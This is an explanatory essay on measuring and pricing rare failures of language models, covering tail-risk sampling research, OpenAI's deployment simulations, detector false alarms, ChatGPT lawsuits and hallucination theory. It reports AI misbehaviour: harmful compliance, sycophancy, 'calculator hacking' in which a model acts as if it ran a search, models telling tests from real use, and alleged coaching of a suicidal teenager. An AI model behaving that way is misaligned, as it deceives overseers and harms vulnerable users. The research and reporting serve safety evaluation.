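Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same harmful answer in many different wordings. Sampling whole answers solves this problem but takes a lot of computation. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. This required more than three million answers per model and could measure probabilities only down to about one in 10,000.

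The results show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the failures that repeated sampling finds. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave only its likeliest answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it did so at least once for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

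Angell and colleagues get similar estimates from far fewer samples with importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample answers from that, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. If $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing the answer $y$, $q(y)$ is the unsafe version's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from $k$ samples is

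$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model writes a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version writes it once in ten. Each appearance in the unsafe version's samples is then weighted by 0.001, the ratio of the two rates. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 50 times, so the estimated rate for the original model is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

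To make the unsafe version, they record the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes text, for a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones. The difference between the two sets' average activations is a direction in the network's internal space, and adding a multiple of it while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. If the multiple is too large, though, the unsafe version writes things that the original almost never would, and the corrections become erratic. They therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, and use only the original model after the first part of the answer. They search over these settings for the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

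In tests, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. It also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (flattery or agreement that the facts do not support), and it helped most where bad answers were rarest.

With cheap estimates they could also ask how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million. A rephrasing had 19%. A tester who used only the first wording would have reported a very safe model. (Their 10,000-sample comparison is too small to confirm a figure like one in a million, but sampling did confirm that the riskiest rephrasings produced harmful answers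 much sooner.)

They then applied extreme value theory to their estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests, and closely predicted how risky the worst of the other 70% would be. This suggests that a developer could use estimates for whole answers in place of the fixed sentences of Jones and colleagues. But all of these requests were rewordings of the same 309, so the unseen requests were similar to the ones used for the prediction.

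Building the unsafe version requires the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside tester of a commercial model usually doesn't. Another language model judges which answers are harmful, and it makes mistakes. If the original model has a kind of failure that the steering does not make more likely, a few hundred samples may contain none of it, and the estimate will then be too low.

### Sampling the inputs that fail

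Kim and colleagues instead reduce the number of samples needed through their choice of inputs. They took word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school math questions, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks that could be filled in about 100,000 ways per problem. When they ran gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with little reasoning, 82% of its mistakes on a problem about juggling occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its mistakes on another problem when an area was 35, and it tended to get 35 × 43 wrong.

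If failures cluster like this, uniform sampling wastes nearly all its effort on inputs that the model handles well. The remedy is the cross-entropy method, which learns where the failures are:

1. Fill the blanks at random and run the model.
2. Find the values that appear in the failures, and make them more likely in the next round.
3. Repeat, for ten rounds in these experiments.
4. Estimate the failure rate from the skewed sample, weighting each failure by the probability of its input under the original distribution divided by its probability under the skewed one.

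Between 10% and 50% of the final sample still comes from the original distribution, so that no input drops out entirely.

In the best case, which was one problem with one model, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. Elsewhere the reduction was mostly between none and a factor of 17, and for gpt-oss-20b it never reached a factor of seven. Kim and colleagues had each model answer several times and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. The reduction also depends on the number of votes. With four votes instead of 16, it was only 6% in the best case.

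Despite its title, the paper mostly pins down failure rates for models with three or four nines of reliability (99.9% or 99.99%). It does show that measuring such low rates is worthwhile. On one problem, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 0.0254% of the time and the other 0.0614%, more than twice as often. An ordinary benchmark with a thousand questions would probably show no difference between them.

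A template has a known list of blanks and a correct answer for every combination. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has either for the messages people send to a chatbot. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get around this by inventing a distribution of prompts. They draw random numbers, and a fixed rule based on the vocabulary of an openly available model turns the numbers into strings of words. They then approach the rare event in stages. To find the chance of an extremely long answer, for example, they could find the length that the longest tenth of answers exceed, generate more prompts whose answers exceed that length, and find the longest tenth among those. Three such stages reach events with a probability of one in 1,000, although each stage only has to measure a probability of one in ten.

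This method needs no access to the model's weights, and it produced estimates for two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. The behaviours tested were runaway length and, for the open models, also endless repetition. Since no user writes prompts this way, the probabilities are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often customers will see a failure. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as deployment rates.

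### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a popular product already has a sample of what users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses it. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the unreleased model. Language models then check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and after release OpenAI tests it by running the same graders on real traffic.

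OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a study that used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, in 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, and the older test did so in seven.

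Some of the errors were large. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search ("calculator hacking") in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and calculated that with a perfect copy of the live product the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, better engineering can remove much of the error.

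They also compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a much lazier prediction, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. On the measure they had chosen in advance, the simulation did no better on average. Many rates had barely moved between the two models, which makes the lazy prediction hard to beat. Where rates had changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in eight cases out of 11. (The forecasts were not quite made in advance, either. The team revised them after the release, though before anyone on it had looked at the results.)

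Real conversations have another advantage, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and close to 100% of conventional tests.

The method works best for chat. An agent's actions depend on files and services that change all the time, and running an untested model on the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had the original records and a copy of the code, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

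Replaying conversations is still plain sampling, though, so it has the same trouble measuring rare failures. OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume of three billion messages a day, such a failure could happen up to 15,000 times a day. A new kind of misbehaviour must be even more common to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A failure is nearly certain to occur that often only if its rate is at least about 2.9 per 100,000, which is more than 85,000 a day at ChatGPT's volume. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could over-sample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, which is importance sampling again.

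### Counting failures after release

After release, at three billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure occurs about 3,000 times a day. These failures are hard to find because people cannot read that many messages and automated detectors make mistakes.

Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains a certain failure. A detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of the failures, and 99% specificity, meaning that it passes 99% of the harmless messages. In a million messages, this happens:

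| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms, and 99 of them, about 1%, are correct. Harmless messages outnumber failures so heavily that even a good detector, which wrongly flags only 1% of them, raises mostly false alarms. If the failure rate were one in a million, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at a failure rate of one in 10,000, the detector would need a specificity of 99.99%.

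OpenAI faces this problem with conversations about mental health. A footnote to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms. It gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear at the same rate, in 0.01% of messages, and bad replies to those messages must be rarer still.

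False alarms also distort the measured rate. In the example, the detector flags 1.01% of messages, about a hundred times the true rate of 0.01%. A developer who knows the detector's specificity exactly can subtract the expected false alarms. But if the developer believes the specificity is 99% and it is really 99.02%, the corrected failure rate comes out below zero. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly change the reported figures.

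The graders in the replay experiments have the same weakness. Because the same grader checks both the simulated and the real replies, its errors are likely to affect both sets of results. A forecast can therefore closely match the rate measured in production while both differ from the true rate of misbehavior.

People can read a random sample of the alarms. Among 10,000 alarms, they would find about 98 real failures, enough to estimate the share of correct alarms to within about a fifth of its value. Multiplying that share by the total number of alarms estimates how many failures the detector caught, without needing to know its specificity. But the readers have to agree on what counts as a failure, and in OpenAI's mental health work even clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

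The failures the detector missed are harder to count. In the example, one in every 990,000 unflagged messages is a missed failure. To show with 95% confidence that such misses are rarer than one in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million unflagged messages and find no failures. A developer can instead run the detector on known failures and see how many it catches, but that measures its sensitivity only to the kinds of failure already found.

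## When does a rare failure cost the developer enough to be worth fixing?

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million messages and engineers could remove it for $1 million. A service with three billion messages a day would have about 1.1 million such failures a year, so the repair would pay for itself within a year if the average failure cost the company more than about 91 cents. On a service with one million messages a day, the average failure would have to cost about $2,740 for the repair to pay for itself as quickly.

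For the developer, whether a rare failure is worth fixing depends on its private cost, the part of the loss that the developer bears, rather than its social cost, the total loss to everyone. Most failures cost the developer nothing, because the user ignores the bad answer or suffers from it and never blames the chatbot, but a few cost millions. The average cost of a failure therefore depends on how often failures lead to a lawsuit, bad publicity, a regulator's complaint, extra work for staff, a lost customer or a higher insurance bill.

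### How failures cost developers money

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his death and, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, but it will have to pay its lawyers even if it wins the case.

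The press was already covering similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* lists several from those weeks, including a Wall Street Journal report on a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. The week after the Raine suit, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan to improve protections for teenagers and people in distress. OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the coverage may have changed only the timing.

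Regulators can demand changes to the product as well as money. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Report. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a fine. OpenAI's spokesman replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

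Support work costs money even when nobody sues, and some cases also lead to lawsuits. In June 2025, OpenAI deactivated a ChatGPT account that its automated systems had flagged for content about gun violence. Authorities say the account's owner killed eight people in and near a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. Survivors and families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators had reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI says the claims about its internal decisions are false, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

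A mistaken review can also lead to a lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI's systems deactivated his account, that an employee restored it the next day, and that OpenAI did not follow up when she reported him.

The number of cases makes careful review expensive. At three billion messages a day, the 0.01% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would come to 300,000. If employees spent two minutes on each, OpenAI would need 1,250 people working eight-hour days, not counting time spent on any false alarms.

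It is harder to document the business customers a developer loses, because companies that drop a supplier seldom explain why in public. The clearest figures are for sales that other businesses lost because of an AI's errors. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that false statements in Google's AI Overviews cost it $25 million in sales during 2024, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The company is suing Google for more than $110 million. Unless Google loses or settles the case, Wolf River will bear almost all of that loss.

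### Insurance and simultaneous claims

An insurer can turn an uncertain future loss into a yearly premium, and can do so cheaply when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year on average, and between $80 million and $120 million in 95% of years. Now suppose all the businesses use the same language model, and once in a hundred years a fault in it causes a claim from every one of them. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year.

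Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the broker Aon, said the insurance industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses, but the risk of simultaneous claims is probably only part of the reason. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase over time. That concern would apply even if the claims were independent. AIG also said it had no plans to use the exclusions immediately.

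In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. A broker quoted in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) said that some policies go further, with an "absolute AI exclusion". But insurers have not withdrawn altogether. The law firm Jones Day, which advises policyholders, wrote in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that traditional policies still covered many AI losses. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step".

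These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI. For the largest developers, the cover on offer is too small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, reports that Munich Re insures against model errors for up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

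A developer without enough insurance pays for its own failures, which gives it more reason to prevent them, at least up to the point where a loss would bankrupt it. Insurance can also encourage prevention if the insurer tests the product first. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, looks for vulnerabilities in a model before covering it. It does not insure mental health applications or anything related to medical diagnosis.

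### Mental health conversations on ChatGPT

OpenAI has published more about rare and dangerous conversations in mental health than in any other area. In October 2025, it estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of a crisis in a given week. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that share can be converted into a number of people.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
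|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* gives a higher figure for that row, 1.35 million people a week, because it uses a count of 900 million users, which OpenAI published in February 2026.

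None of these figures is a failure rate. They describe how often people who may be in distress use ChatGPT, and many of those people may have received good replies. Let $d$ be the share of messages that show signs of a crisis and $b$ the share of replies to those messages that are bad. The failure rate per message is then

$$p = d \times b.$$

OpenAI estimated the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent ($d$) and claimed that the share of bad replies to them ($b$) had fallen. It did not say how large $b$ was in real use, so the number of bad replies is unknown. If ChatGPT received three billion messages a day, about 1.5 million of them would show such signs. That would mean 15,000 bad replies a day if 1% of the replies were bad, or 150,000 if 10% were.

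OpenAI had just changed ChatGPT to lower $b$. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed replies and rated their safety. OpenAI then trained its default model, GPT-5, to recognise distress better, calm conversations down, avoid affirming delusions and point people towards professional help. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

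According to OpenAI, these changes cut the rate of replies that did not fully meet its standards by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. A 65% fall adds a little under half a nine of reliability, and an 80% fall adds about seven tenths of a nine. A reply can fall short of OpenAI's standards without hurting anybody, and OpenAI did not report whether the most harmful replies fell by the same proportion.

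The clinicians also compared replies from the new GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 about severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. OpenAI measured larger reductions in real use, but the two sets of figures have different baselines and involve different conversations, so they don't contradict each other.

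In a third test, OpenAI used automated graders on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area. On suicide and self-harm, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. On psychosis, mania and related problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose conversations likely to make the model fail, so the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm does not apply to replies to suicidal users in general.

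These figures all come from OpenAI, which wrote the standards, ran the measurements and recruited the clinicians. The clinicians' ratings are the closest thing to an outside check, though the clinicians disagreed with one another in about a quarter of cases. The direction of the change is believable because all three methods show it, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025, which notify parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT.

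### The lawsuits so far

After the Raine family sued, lawyers filed seven more suits in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025).

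On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought the California cases together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* so that one court could handle their shared questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counted 12. Five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

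The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to the local news report *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. He told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

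OpenAI also faces 37 federal suits from survivors and families from Tumbler Ridge, and several suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over the suicide of the man in the Connecticut case (Daily Journal, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued in October. Those eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

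OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says the chatbot directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. If the count is right, most of ChatGPT's replies about suicide were what OpenAI wanted. The dispute is about the other replies, so an average over the whole conversation would not settle it.

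Some of OpenAI's other arguments could affect many cases at once. In the Florida State University suits, it argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). American product liability law traditionally covers products, not services, so a court that agreed would probably reject the product liability claims. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. Courts also have to decide whether chatbot output is protected speech, and whether Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protects chatbot developers.

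By early December 2026, none of these cases appeared to have produced a verdict against OpenAI or a public settlement. The best-known earlier case, against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old, was settled before the court ruled on the main claims. In a social media case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars, and the judge let the verdict stand in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn it.

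A few lawsuits can make the average failure expensive, even if nearly all failures lead to none. As an invented example, suppose that ChatGPT gave 15,000 bad replies a day to people with suicidal thoughts, or about 5.5 million in a year, and that these led to 33 lawsuits costing OpenAI $10 million each. The total would be $330 million, or $60 per bad reply. If OpenAI won most of the cases and spent $1 million on each, the average would be $6. OpenAI has to decide how much to spend on prevention years before it knows which figure is closer to the true cost.

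### How far would a company lower the failure rate?

The opening example assumed that a repair removes a failure completely. More often, a developer can keep lowering the rate by spending more. The following model is an illustration, not a description of any company's accounts. Let $N$ be the number of messages a year, $p$ the failure rate per message, $L$ the developer's private cost per failure, and $C(p)$ the yearly cost of keeping the rate down to $p$. The developer chooses $p$ to minimise

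$$C(p) + NLp.$$

At the best failure rate, cutting failures by another 1% costs as much as it saves, which is 1% of $NLp$, the yearly cost of the remaining failures. The result therefore depends on how quickly further cuts become more expensive.

Suppose first that each extra nine of reliability costs the same amount as the one before, so that $C(p) = k\ln(1/p)$ for some constant $k$. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

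$$-\frac{k}{p} + NL = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{k}{NL}, \qquad Np = \frac{k}{L}.$$

When a service grows tenfold, its failure rate falls to a tenth, so the expected number of failures stays at $k/L$ at any size.

Now suppose that each extra nine multiplies the cost by ten, so that $C(p) = k/p$. Then

$$-\frac{k}{p^2} + NL = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \sqrt{\frac{k}{NL}}, \qquad Np = \sqrt{\frac{kN}{L}}.$$

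The failure rate falls as the service grows, but more slowly than the number of messages rises. A service that handles a hundred times as many messages will have ten times as many failures, even though each message is a tenth as likely to fail.

The table compares the two cases for a failure that costs the developer $10 on average. Both cases start from the same failure rate because $k$ is $1 million in the first and $100 in the second. For comparison, three billion messages a day is about 1.1 trillion a year.

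| Messages a year | Best rate if each nine costs the same | Failures a year | Best rate if each nine costs ten times more | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 billion | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 1 in 316,000 | 3.2 million |

In both cases, growth gives the developer a reason to lower the failure rate, but not the total number of failures. That number would fall as the service grows only if further cuts to the rate became cheaper as the failure became rarer, or if a single repair eliminated the failure. One such repair, switching to another software library, ended OpenAI's database crashes. A single repair seems less likely to end every bad reply to a person in crisis.

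Unlike growth, a higher cost to the developer per failure reduces the number of failures in both cases. If courts made each failure four times as expensive for the developer, the number would fall to a quarter in the first case and to half in the second. The unsettled legal questions therefore matter a great deal for prevention. The model treats $L$ as fixed, although a larger company may attract more lawsuits and press coverage for the same mistake.

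Some failures may also bring in money. The states allege that OpenAI's models flattered users and imitated human emotion to keep them engaged. If a behaviour earns the developer an average of $g$ each time it occurs, its net private cost is $L - g$, and the developer will tolerate more of it. If $g$ is larger than $L$, the developer has no financial reason to reduce the behaviour. The states have not proved their allegation, and OpenAI says it now trains ChatGPT to encourage people's relationships with others. But because such gains are possible, an expensive lawsuit does not by itself show that a failure is unprofitable.

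The number of bad replies in mental health conversations depends on ChatGPT's growth as well as OpenAI's repairs. If OpenAI cut the rate of bad replies by 65%, as it claims, and the improvement has lasted, ChatGPT would need to grow from 800 million weekly users to about 2.3 billion before the number of bad replies returned to its old level. With the 1.2 billion users reported in 2026, the number would be about half what it was before the update. This assumes that each user sends as many messages as before, on average, and that the same share of messages show signs of a crisis.

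## Why did reducing hallucination become a product priority?

Few ChatGPT conversations end in a lawsuit, but regular users keep running into hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Developers now work hard to reduce them and advertise the results. This effort isn't strong evidence against the claim that developers neglect rare failures, because hallucination isn't rare according to the published figures.

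### How common are false statements?

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available, and used another language model to check the facts in its replies. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that the fast model, gpt-5-main, made at least one major factual error in 11.6% of its responses, compared with 20.6% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. The slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did so in 4.8%, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, o3. If all of ChatGPT's three billion daily messages resembled the test prompts, an error rate of 11.6% would mean about 350 million faulty answers a day. The real number is lower because many messages don't ask for facts.

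These rates are rough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, notes that human checkers agreed with the grading model on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Comparing two models' rates from the same grader is safer than trusting either rate alone.

A model's measured hallucination rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose partly because GPT-4 got them wrong. Without web search, gpt-5-thinking gave false answers to 40% of them. Vectara, an AI company, measures how often a model adds something false when it summarises a document. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives GPT-5's rate on that test as 1.4%. According to OpenAI's *Update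 to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a later model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, had a hallucination rate below 1% with web search in each of five fields, including law and tax.

| Model | Test | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | SimpleQA, no web search | Question | 40% |
| gpt-5-main | ChatGPT-like prompts, web search | Response with a major error | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT-like prompts, web search | Response with a major error | 4.8% |
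| gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT-like prompts, web search | Claim | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Vectara's summaries | Summary | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Five professional fields, web search | Claim | Under 1% |

Measuring errors per claim can make a model seem more accurate than its users find it to be. In OpenAI's test, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 factual claims per response, so a 4.5% error rate per claim means roughly one false claim, major or minor, for every three responses.

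Newer models hallucinate less often, but their rates are still measured in percentage points. The Next Web (2026) reports, without naming the test, that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. A rate of 4.2% is 42,000 times as high as a one-in-a-million failure rate.

Hallucination is common, but particular kinds can still be rare. Suppose that one message in 1,000 asks a legal question, that 1% of the answers contain a false statement, and that one false statement in 100 makes somebody miss a deadline or lose a case. At these invented rates, the failure occurs once in ten million messages, or 300 times a day at ChatGPT's volume. A developer could greatly reduce hallucination overall without reducing these legal failures.

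### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known explanation of why hallucination persists. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

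Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only true statements is, roughly speaking, at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half drawn at random from the set $E$ of plausible falsehoods. Use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the classifier mislabels a share $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ of the mixture, the share of false statements that the model itself generates satisfies

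$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $V$ is the set of true statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model gives to the statements it favours and how often they really occur. Ordinary pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small too, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If the training text holds no information about certain people's birthdays, the classifier can only toss a coin, so $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is about one half and nearly every birthday the model generates for those people is false.

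To estimate how many such gaps there are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. With $s$ for the share of facts that appear once and $N$ for the number of statements, they prove that with at least 99% probability

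$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E|$ is now 364, the number of wrong dates per person. In the example this is $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta$, or about 18% if the model is well calibrated.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a simpler form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Despite that title, the 2025 paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would imitate human writing poorly.

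### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful, and they could then teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability $c$, guessing scores $c$ points on average and abstaining scores zero. Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even a birthday picked at random with a one-in-365 chance of being right.

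Now let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 that the instructions state openly. Guessing pays on average only if

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(1-t) > (1-c)t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > t.$$

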